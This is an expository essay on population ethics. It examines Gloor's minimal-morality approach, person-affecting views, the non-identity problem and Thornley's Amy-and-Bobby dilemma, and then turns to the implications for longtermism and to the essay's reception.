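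Gloor concedes that person-affecting views tend to violate this principle or the transitivity of "better than". He would count this against a theory of what is best for possible people. But in a reply to the post, he said that nobody has to find a theory that keeps the person-affecting attitude and also gives precise, consistent guidance on what is best for the people we create. Someone with that attitude can make do with rules about what not to do to those people.

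His reply was general, but it can be applied to the table. Looking only at the hundred, a person-affecting altruist likes B best and considers A and C equal. She then asks whether choosing B would show too little concern for the ten billion. If C is available, it probably would, because she could raise each of them from 41 to 100 by giving each of the hundred one point less. That leaves A and C, and she may choose either. If C is not available, nobody in B has a complaint, so she can choose B. C matters because it offers an easy way to do better by the newcomers, and rules of decency often depend on what alternatives are available. For example, serving a guest dry bread is rude only if the host has better food to offer.

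This solution still has a drawback. When all three options are available, the altruist may choose A but not B, even though B is better for every existing person and everyone else in it is happy. Gloor can reply that she was free to choose C, but he can't say that she ought to prefer C to A unless she adopts an ideal that gives weight to possible people. Readers who find C obviously better will not be satisfied with a view that makes preferring it optional.

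### Alice and the three trades

Preferences that shift with the available options can also lead a person to lose money over a series of choices. Shah imagines three worlds that differ only in what happens to Alice: in World 1 she never exists, in World 2 she will be slightly happy, and in World 3 she will be very happy. Someone who wants to make people happy but is neutral about making happy people will accept a cent to move from World 1 to World 2. They will then pay a dollar to move to World 3, because Alice is happier there. Finally, they will accept a cent to return to World 1, because they are neutral about whether Alice exists, and so end up back where they started with 98 cents less.

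Shah suggested a way out, and Gloor agreed with it. The rule is that you create only people whose preferences you have satisfied as well as you can. Someone who follows it refuses the cent offered in the first trade, because she could make Alice much happier for a dollar. But the rule asks more than minimal morality does, which requires better lives for new people only when they are easy to provide. If making Alice very happy cost ten thousand dollars, minimal morality might allow the first trade, and the eventual loss could be far greater. The altruist can still avoid this loss by looking ahead. If she knows that the third trade is coming, she knows that Alice may never exist, so her ideal gives her no reason to spend that much on Alice. Shah's argument works against people who don't look ahead, and he says that these are the people he has in mind.

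### Amy and Bobby

Gloor admits that he has no satisfying answer to the non-identity problem. Our choices often determine who will exist, so the same act may bring a person into existence and give her a worse life than someone else would have had in her place. Bramble discusses an example from the philosopher David Boonin in *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*. Wilma's doctor tells her that a child she conceives now will have a serious disability but a life worth living. If she first takes a pill every day for two months, she will have a healthy child. She finds this inconvenient and conceives at once. Wilma seems to act wrongly, but her child has no complaint, because if Wilma had taken the pills, she would have had a different child.

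In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley (2024) builds on this problem to argue against every view that permits but does not require us to create happy people when nothing else is at stake. His simplest case is a choice between creating Amy at wellbeing level 1 and creating Bobby at level 100. Narrow person-affecting views permit either choice, while wide ones require creating Bobby.

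Against narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both Amy and Bobby at level 10 to the options of creating Amy alone at 1 or Bobby alone at 100. A defender of a narrow view might still permit creating Amy alone, although creating both would be better for Amy and would add another good life. She might permit creating both, although this lowers Bobby from 100 to 10 merely to add a mediocre life. Or she might permit only creating Bobby alone, but then adding an option that nobody may choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone. Thornley compares this last response to a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when told there was also cherry. In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg also objects to Boonin, who permits creating the worse-off person. Risberg argues that Boonin's reasoning would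 also permit creating someone whose life is not worth living when one could have created someone with a good life.

On wide views, someone who has to create either Amy at level 1 or Bobby at level 100 must choose Bobby. Gloor agrees, as long as choosing Bobby takes little effort. Thornley argues against wide views by splitting the choice in two, so that a person first decides whether to create Amy and later decides whether to create Bobby. A person-affecting view permits either answer each time. But if she creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby, she gets the result that wide views forbid in the single choice.

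The forum post illustrates this with two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing. If the levers are tied together, a person can pull only both or neither, and wide views forbid pulling both. It would be strange if untying them made this permissible, so suppose that pulling both is always wrong. Then anyone who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right one. If past choices make no difference, someone who has not pulled the left lever must not pull the right one either. Everyone would then have to create Bobby, which no person-affecting view accepts.

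A defender of a wide view must therefore accept that whether an act is permissible depends on how the levers work or on what the person did before. Suppose a friend asks whether she may have a child. If past choices matter, she must have the child if she already has one who is less happy than this one would be. But if she once declined to have a happier child, she must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

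A reader of *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) objected that the paper treats Amy and Bobby as if they had identities before anyone created them. Thornley answered by restating the cases as choices about which pairs of egg and sperm to combine, and his argument still works in that form.

### Gloor's veil of ignorance

Gloor responded by placing Amy and Bobby behind a veil of ignorance, where neither knows who would be at level 1 and who at level 100. If both are anti-natalists, they will ask their creator to create nobody, and if both are totalists, they will ask her to create them both. If they disagree, they might settle on creating only the person at 100. Neither would ask her to create only the person at 1. A creator who does this when she could easily have done otherwise has shown that she gave possible people no thought. Gloor added that her choice is not "99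 units bad", and that a good enough reason can justify it.

When the choices come one after the other, Gloor judges each decision when it is made. A person should not create Amy on a whim while planning to pass up Bobby. Once Amy exists, whether to create Bobby is a new decision, and the earlier one no longer matters.

Thornley had already considered views of this kind. He thinks intentions often affect how much we should blame someone, but doubts that they ever affect what she may do. On such views, two people could make the same choices, with the same results for Amy and Bobby, and only one would have acted wrongly, because only she had planned it from the start. Michael St. Jules, a commenter on the post, suggested that anyone who creates Amy should bind herself in advance to creating Bobby. Thornley asked why she would have to, since binding herself does nothing for Amy. If it is better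 for Bobby, it is hard to see why she wouldn't have to create him even if Amy had never been an option.

Bramble gives Gloor some support on intentions. He imagines that Wilma skips the pills and tries to conceive at once but, by a fluke, fails. She seems to have acted just as badly, although there is no child she could have wronged. Bramble concludes that her act is wrong because of the character trait it reflects, such as self-absorption. "Don't be a jerk" can also be read as a rule about how much consideration we show others, which may reasonably take intentions into account. But Gloor would still have to explain which attitudes are bad. Bramble explains what is wrong with emotional coldness by appealing to things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and an anti-realist cannot simply adopt that explanation.

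Another defence does not depend on intentions. Before anyone exists, a person can still create only Bobby, so she should not choose a plan that leads to Amy alone. Once she has created Amy, she can no longer bring about a world with only Bobby. St. Jules proposed a rule like this, and it explains why tying the levers together matters, because tying them changes which outcomes she can still bring about. It also fits Gloor's remark that the later choice is a new decision. The drawback is that someone who sincerely plans to have Bobby as well, and later changes her mind, does nothing wrong at any point but ends up with the one result that neither Amy nor Bobby would have requested. Gloor can tolerate this more easily than a philosopher who thinks the result itself is bad.

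### Does the group bring an axiology back in?

The veil of ignorance represents the interests of possible people as a group, and a reader of Gloor's essay objected that groups have no interests beyond those of their members. Creating Amy alone is not worse for Amy, and it can't be worse for Bobby because he never exists. Saying that the group does worse therefore seems to mean that the outcome contains less value. Gloor acknowledged "a bit of a tension" but denied that an axiology has to follow. He thinks possible people would agree to rule out only acts that are worse on practically every defensible view, and that minimal morality forbids only those acts.

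The result is very incomplete, but it is still a ranking that applies to everyone, and it places Bobby alone above Amy alone. Gloor can stay an anti-realist by saying that the ranking rests on agreement, but the agreement is narrower than he needs. Thornley lists eight philosophers who accept that we may create the worse-off person, including Heyd, whose work Gloor builds on. Gloor would have to call their position indefensible or admit that the rule comes from people who already care about what is best for possible people.

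Putting Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100 also presupposes a way of comparing people who may judge their lives by different standards, as Gloor's monk and entrepreneur do. In Wilma's case, any sensible comparison gives the same answer, but when the possible people want different things from life, we can't use the veil to choose which standard to apply.

Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, offer a way to do without the group. They argue that teleological theories, on which all reasons are reasons to bring about the best state of affairs, cannot explain how anyone is wronged in these cases, but that theories that recognise what we owe to each person regardless of outcomes can. Wilma might then wrong the child she has. This would fit Gloor's view, since he also objects to teleology, but it does not explain why Wilma seems to act just as badly when she fails to conceive.

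Gloor recommends the approach in Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, which pairs people in one outcome with counterparts in another. If Bobby is Amy's counterpart, creating Amy at level 1 instead of Bobby at level 100 counts as a loss of 99. The approach gives the intuitive answer in a single choice, but it is a wide view, so Thornley's argument about successive choices applies to it too.

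Gloor doubts that any particular solution would change the practical priorities of effective altruists. In another of Boonin's examples, a rich society chooses an energy source that makes its members slightly better off but produces toxic waste. Five hundred years later the waste leaks and kills tens of thousands of people, none of whom would have existed under the safer policy. This choice fails Gloor's test because the safer policy would have left the society only slightly worse off. If the safer policy would have made the present generation much poorer, minimal morality might permit the dangerous one, and altruists with different ideals could disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent the leak.

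## What does it imply for longtermism, and how has it been received?

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017. Two years later, in a forum post titled *Longtermism*, he distinguished three strengths of the view. Longtermists in the mildest sense are particularly concerned that the long-run future goes well. Strong longtermists think we should be more concerned about long-run outcomes than about anything else, and very strong longtermists think these outcomes are overwhelmingly important. MacAskill later described the mildest view as the claim that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and the strong view as the claim that it is *the* key priority. He wanted the plain word to mean the mildest view, much as environmentalists claim only that protecting the environment is important. He guessed that most people would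 find the mildest view attractive, and admitted that even supporters of the strong view find it unintuitive.

In *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, Gloor claims that "all but the strongest formulations" of longtermism survive under plausible assumptions, and that the distance between longtermism and its rivals shrinks. He does not derive this conclusion or say whether "strongest" covers one or two of MacAskill's versions. The argument below is a reconstruction from the rest of his framework.

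The mildest version can draw on reasons that apply to everyone, whatever their ideal of altruism. Some disasters that would ruin the long-run future would also kill people who are alive now. MacAskill points out that if extinction is likely this century and we can do a lot to prevent it, the interests of the present generation are enough to justify the work. The people we create would have a complaint if we left them a wretched world that we could easily have improved. Many living people also care about what happens after their deaths. The combined strength of these reasons depends on how large the risks are and how much people care, which is presumably why Gloor mentions plausible assumptions.

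Strong longtermism needs more than this. A totalist can easily arrive at it, because nearly all the people she might benefit live in the future. But nobody has to be a totalist, so strong longtermism can be a personal commitment and not a demand on everyone. Very strong longtermism fails if it means that concern for the future may override everything else, because minimal morality limits what even totalists may do to existing people.

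The weakest part of this reconstruction is the category of people who are sure to exist. Because of the non-identity problem, hardly anyone who will live five hundred years from now is sure to exist as an individual. A person-affecting altruist who takes the category literally owes the people of that time only minimal morality. She would have to appeal to the wishes of living people to justify any large sacrifice for the distant future.

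### A small cut in the risk of extinction

Suppose a project would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand. With 8 billion people alive, the project would save 800,000 of them in expectation. If a trillion future people will exist only if humanity survives, it would also add 100 million future lives in expectation. For the same money, another project would save a million existing people from disease with certainty.

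A person-affecting altruist who counts only lives saved will choose the health project, because a million is more than 800,000. A totalist will choose to reduce the risk of extinction, which she values at 100.8 million lives if she counts every life equally. But if the health project saved only half a million people, both would choose to reduce the risk. They disagree only when the health project saves between 800,000 and 100.8 million people.

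The person-affecting altruist must also consider what existing people want for the future. To make up the missing 200,000 lives, the 8 billion people alive today would have to care, on average, a quarter as much about humanity continuing after them as about their own survival. Some parents and committed longtermists may care that much, but it is a lot to expect of the average person. Existing people's concern for the future can therefore decide a close case, but it cannot make up for the 100 million lives that the totalist counts.

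An anti-natalist considering the same trillion people worries about the unhappy ones. If one in a hundred of them would have a bad life, the project adds a million bad lives in expectation, and she does not think the other 99 million lives compensate for them. The project does harm by her ideal alone. But minimal morality limits what she may do for that ideal. She may not promote extinction, because it would kill 8 billion people, most of whom want to live.

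It is less clear whether she must help reduce the risk when helping is easy. Gloor thinks an anti-natalist should press a button that creates a paradise if the only setback to her ideal is a pinprick. Here the setback is a million bad lives. If such setbacks count toward how demanding a duty is, she may refuse, even though 800,000 existing people would benefit. His wording in the pinprick case suggests they do, but he does not discuss larger setbacks.

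An anti-natalist can also be a longtermist without working on extinction. MacAskill's examples of other ways to improve the long-run future include changing people's values and designing better political institutions before they become hard to change. She could support such work because it would make any future people less likely to suffer.

### Must there be future generations?

One reader of the essay suggested that protecting future generations might be part of minimal morality, because people cooperate across long periods and this might create obligations to those who come later. Gloor doubted that the idea could work without reintroducing intrinsic value. Its defender would have to explain why it is indefensible to put existing people ahead of people who might never exist. Gloor sees no such explanation, because possible people differ in whether they would be glad to have been created.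 Cooperation across time is a better reason to treat later generations well if they exist than to ensure that they exist.

Gloor instead gives an indirect reason for everyone to care about the future. Some effective altruists devote most of their efforts to helping bring flourishing future generations into existence. Minimal morality requires respect for other people's goals, so it may require everyone else to show some concern for the future too, as long as this does not demand much.

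As in the pinprick case, the duty depends on what living people happen to want. The argument also seems to give more weight to people who stake more on their goals, so a movement could increase what others owe it by becoming more fervent. Gloor limits how much minimal morality can require, which reduces this problem.

### Advice for longtermists, and what the public thinks

Gloor makes four recommendations to people who evaluate or promote longtermism. They should acknowledge alternatives to the idea of intrinsic value. They should ask how much other people care about the long run, and let the answer affect how far longtermism applies. They should say that ethics is probably subjective to some degree, and invite others to join them by explaining what future they want and why. Finally, they should treat person-affecting views more fairly.

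He illustrates the last point with a crude argument he remembers hearing, roughly that anyone who refuses to discount the welfare of future people must be a totalist. That argument confuses discounting, which is about when a person lives, with person-affecting views, which are about whether her existence depends on our choice. A person-affecting altruist can give full weight to someone who will certainly be alive in 2150 and little weight to a child a couple might conceive next year.

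The second recommendation would change longtermism the most. On the usual view, how much the long-run future matters is a question for philosophers, and the answer is the same for every altruist. Gloor makes it partly a question about public attitudes, including what people would care about if they were better informed. He suspects that a "non-trivial portion" of people outside effective altruism care a lot about the long run, though not necessarily as totalists do.

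Research by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues bears only indirectly on this guess. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, they asked people to judge imaginary populations. In two of the experiments, participants rated how much better or worse one more person would make a world. They thought a happy person made it better and an unhappy person made it worse, by roughly the same amount. This held whether the world started empty or with ten billion people, though the ratings were more extreme for the empty world.

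However, participants did not reason like consistent totalists. On average, they thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, even when the happiness and suffering were equally intense. In a pilot study, researchers asked 172 people how many happy people would justify creating a world in which ten others suffered, and the median answer was a thousand. Participants liked a high average as well as a high total, which led them to approve of adding suffering people to an even more miserable world if doing so raised the average. When prompted to reflect, they gave more weight to the total.

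These findings support Gloor's suspicion that many people value future lives in ways that do not fit totalism. They also count against the view that ordinary people are neutral about creating happy people. But valuing an extra person in an imaginary world is different from caring about the actual future, and the experiments did not measure what participants would give up for that future. Some participants may also have been thinking of how a new person would affect others. The empty world was meant to rule this out, but Bruers, one expert who evaluated the paper, still expressed only "weak confidence" in the finding that people reject neutrality and the procreation asymmetry.

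### Does the size of the future settle the matter?

A reader of Thornley's post on person-affecting views objected that Gloor could not defend a focus on existing people from an impartial standpoint, because the future could be extremely long. Gloor replied that focusing on existing people and including possible future people are "tied contenders" for what is best impartially, because there is no single correct way to extend equal consideration of interests to people who might never exist. The size of the future is one reason to include them, and the view that we should make people happy rather than make happy people is a reason not to.

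Gloor is right that we cannot settle this by comparing numbers alone. A trillion possible people outweigh 8 billion existing ones only if possible people count, and multiplication cannot establish that. But it doesn't follow that the two approaches are equally defensible, as the earlier claim has it. The reader also observed that even a pure strong longtermist would invest in existing people, since they can make the future go well. The two approaches may therefore differ less in practice than we would expect from the numbers.

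Some defenders of longtermism deny that it depends on totalism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) argues that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are among the few with the best expected effects on the very long-run future, and that this holds on several plausible views of population ethics. It also outlines an argument that any plausible non-consequentialist theory leads to a similar conclusion about what we ought to do. If this is right, Gloor's choice between ideals matters less for longtermism than he thinks. But agreement between several rankings does not show that any of them is binding, and the argument about what we ought to do is controversial.

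Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism conflicts with a plausible scepticism about aggregation, which means adding up many people's small benefits until they outweigh one person's large benefit. Long-term projects often improve the prospects of each member of an enormous group by a tiny amount. In the example above, reducing the risk of extinction raises each living person's chance of survival by one in ten thousand. Sceptics about aggregation may give priority to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, because she has far more to lose.

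Contractualists often share this scepticism because they ask whether we can justify an act to each person it affects. As its title indicates, Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* connects contractualism with support for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. Gloor calls minimal morality contractualist in spirit, and he too denies that a group's size automatically creates an overwhelming duty to it. But he leaves altruists free to add up benefits, so a totalist on his view can reach conclusions that these contractualists would reject. Curran also assumes in related work that future people have the same sort of complaints about their well-being as present people do. Gloor would agree about complaints of mistreatment, but he does not think that people who never come to exist have a complaint about not existing.

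### Conflicting ideals in the far future

In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) come close to Gloor's view on one important point. They think people with power are unlikely to come to agree about what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it, especially if moral realism is false. An anti-realist may say that she should follow the values she would have after ideal reflection. But people will disagree about which arguments should persuade them, how much to trust their first intuitions, and how far to let reflection change their values.

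Their argument also creates a difficulty for Gloor, who expects an altruist to get clear guidance by adopting an ideal such as totalism. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even two people who both became classical utilitarians could want very different futures, because they could still disagree about which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has yet had. Totalism would then be a large family of ideals that imply different uses of the same galaxy.

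Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that both sides consider improvements. For example, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians. Gloor's totalist and anti-natalist could make a similar bargain, with the totalist creating many happy people but taking great care to prevent bad lives. Such bargains would put Gloor's appeal to cooperation into practice. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could also gain concessions by threatening to create what others find terrible. These threats are especially dangerous for anyone who gives more weight to suffering than to happiness. Gloor's rule "Don't be a jerk" forbids them, but he has no way to ensure that powerful people obey it.

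If people's values do not converge, each person might conclude that seeking power for herself is the best way to get a good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly resist this conclusion by giving more weight to the possibility that very different beings would converge on the same values, because more is at stake if they would. Gloor answers more simply that other people's goals limit what anyone may do in pursuit of her ideal, whether or not values converge.

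MacAskill adds that if people did not converge, his own values would probably be closer to contemporary common sense, and he would be less likely to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale. This is only one person's prediction about himself, but it suggests that at least one leading longtermist's strongest concerns for the future depend partly on an expectation of convergence that Gloor rejects.

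### Reception and later debate

Readers often found the essay interesting but difficult. One called it "extraordinarily long and hard to comprehend" and asked for a shorter version in simpler English. Another praised how comprehensive it was and asked detailed questions, but said he could not yet explain the view faithfully to someone else. Gloor had warned that people tend to interpret a new framework in terms of their old one. He thought his flowchart was a reasonable place to start but conceded that it leaves out minimal morality.

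Gloor restated his defence of person-affecting views much more clearly in 2024, under Thornley's post. He added that altruists drawn to more than one ideal can act on a compromise between them, as if the ideals had seats in a parliament.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and philosophy of progress, reached a related position independently. In comments on a draft of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he rejected the idea of ranking populations. He could not imagine having the power to choose between worlds with different populations, and he asked for whom and for what purpose one would be better. He proposed judging a society by how it came about. If people pursued good goals by honest means, under institutions that protected their rights, he did not see how anyone could say that a different population would have been better.

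Gloor called this a more radical version of his own view. He agreed that it is strange to rank populations without regard to what the people in them want, but he thought altruists still need opinions about whether to create people, because refusing to form any implies that the subject does not matter. His reply is persuasive because a government deciding how to support families will affect how many people are born, and it cannot choose a policy just by checking that its methods are fair.

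In later comments, Gloor has mostly defended the attitude to moral uncertainty that his framework requires. A common way to handle such uncertainty is to weight each theory by the probability that it is true. Suppose the person-affecting altruist in the extinction example gives totalism a 1% chance. She would then count the 100 million future lives as one million, and adding the 800,000 existing people makes the extinction project look better than the health project. Even a small credence in totalism can therefore lead her to act like a totalist.

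An anti-realist can reject the first step, since she does not believe there is a fact about which theory is correct. Carlsmith, who also writes about ethics without moral realism, suggests that moral thinking is a very general way of deciding what to do. If so, uncertainty about population ethics is closer to indecision than to ignorance. But a similar calculation can still apply. If the altruist wants to follow the values she would hold after careful reflection, and thinks there is a 1% chance that she would then be a totalist, she may have reason to give totalism some weight now.

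Gloor thinks an anti-realist does not have to keep the question open. It can be sensible, in his view, to form a conviction early if she understands the rival views well enough to argue for them convincingly, or if she fears that long reflection would change her values in ways she does not want. He thinks the assumption that an anti-realist can never be wrong about her own values is a bad reason to do so. He also warns against postponing every decision merely because other people have different intuitions.

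Gloor has a more ambitious argument against people who are confident moral realists but uncertain about what morality requires. He asks how they can be confident that there are moral facts if they see them so unclearly. One reply, in a forum post on strong philosophical views, is that we may never know how life began, yet we can still be sure that there is a fact about it and that it involves chemistry and biology. This comparison shows that uncertainty about particular answers need not undermine confidence that answers exist, but not that ethics resembles biology, which Gloor denies.

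Gloor and the post's author agreed that bargaining between moral views could be a sensible way to act under either theory. In practice, they disagree about people who have already made up their minds. The post's author thinks such people should usually be less sure of themselves. Gloor thinks some of them can reasonably give totalism no weight in their own ideal, though they still owe totalists the respect that minimal morality requires.
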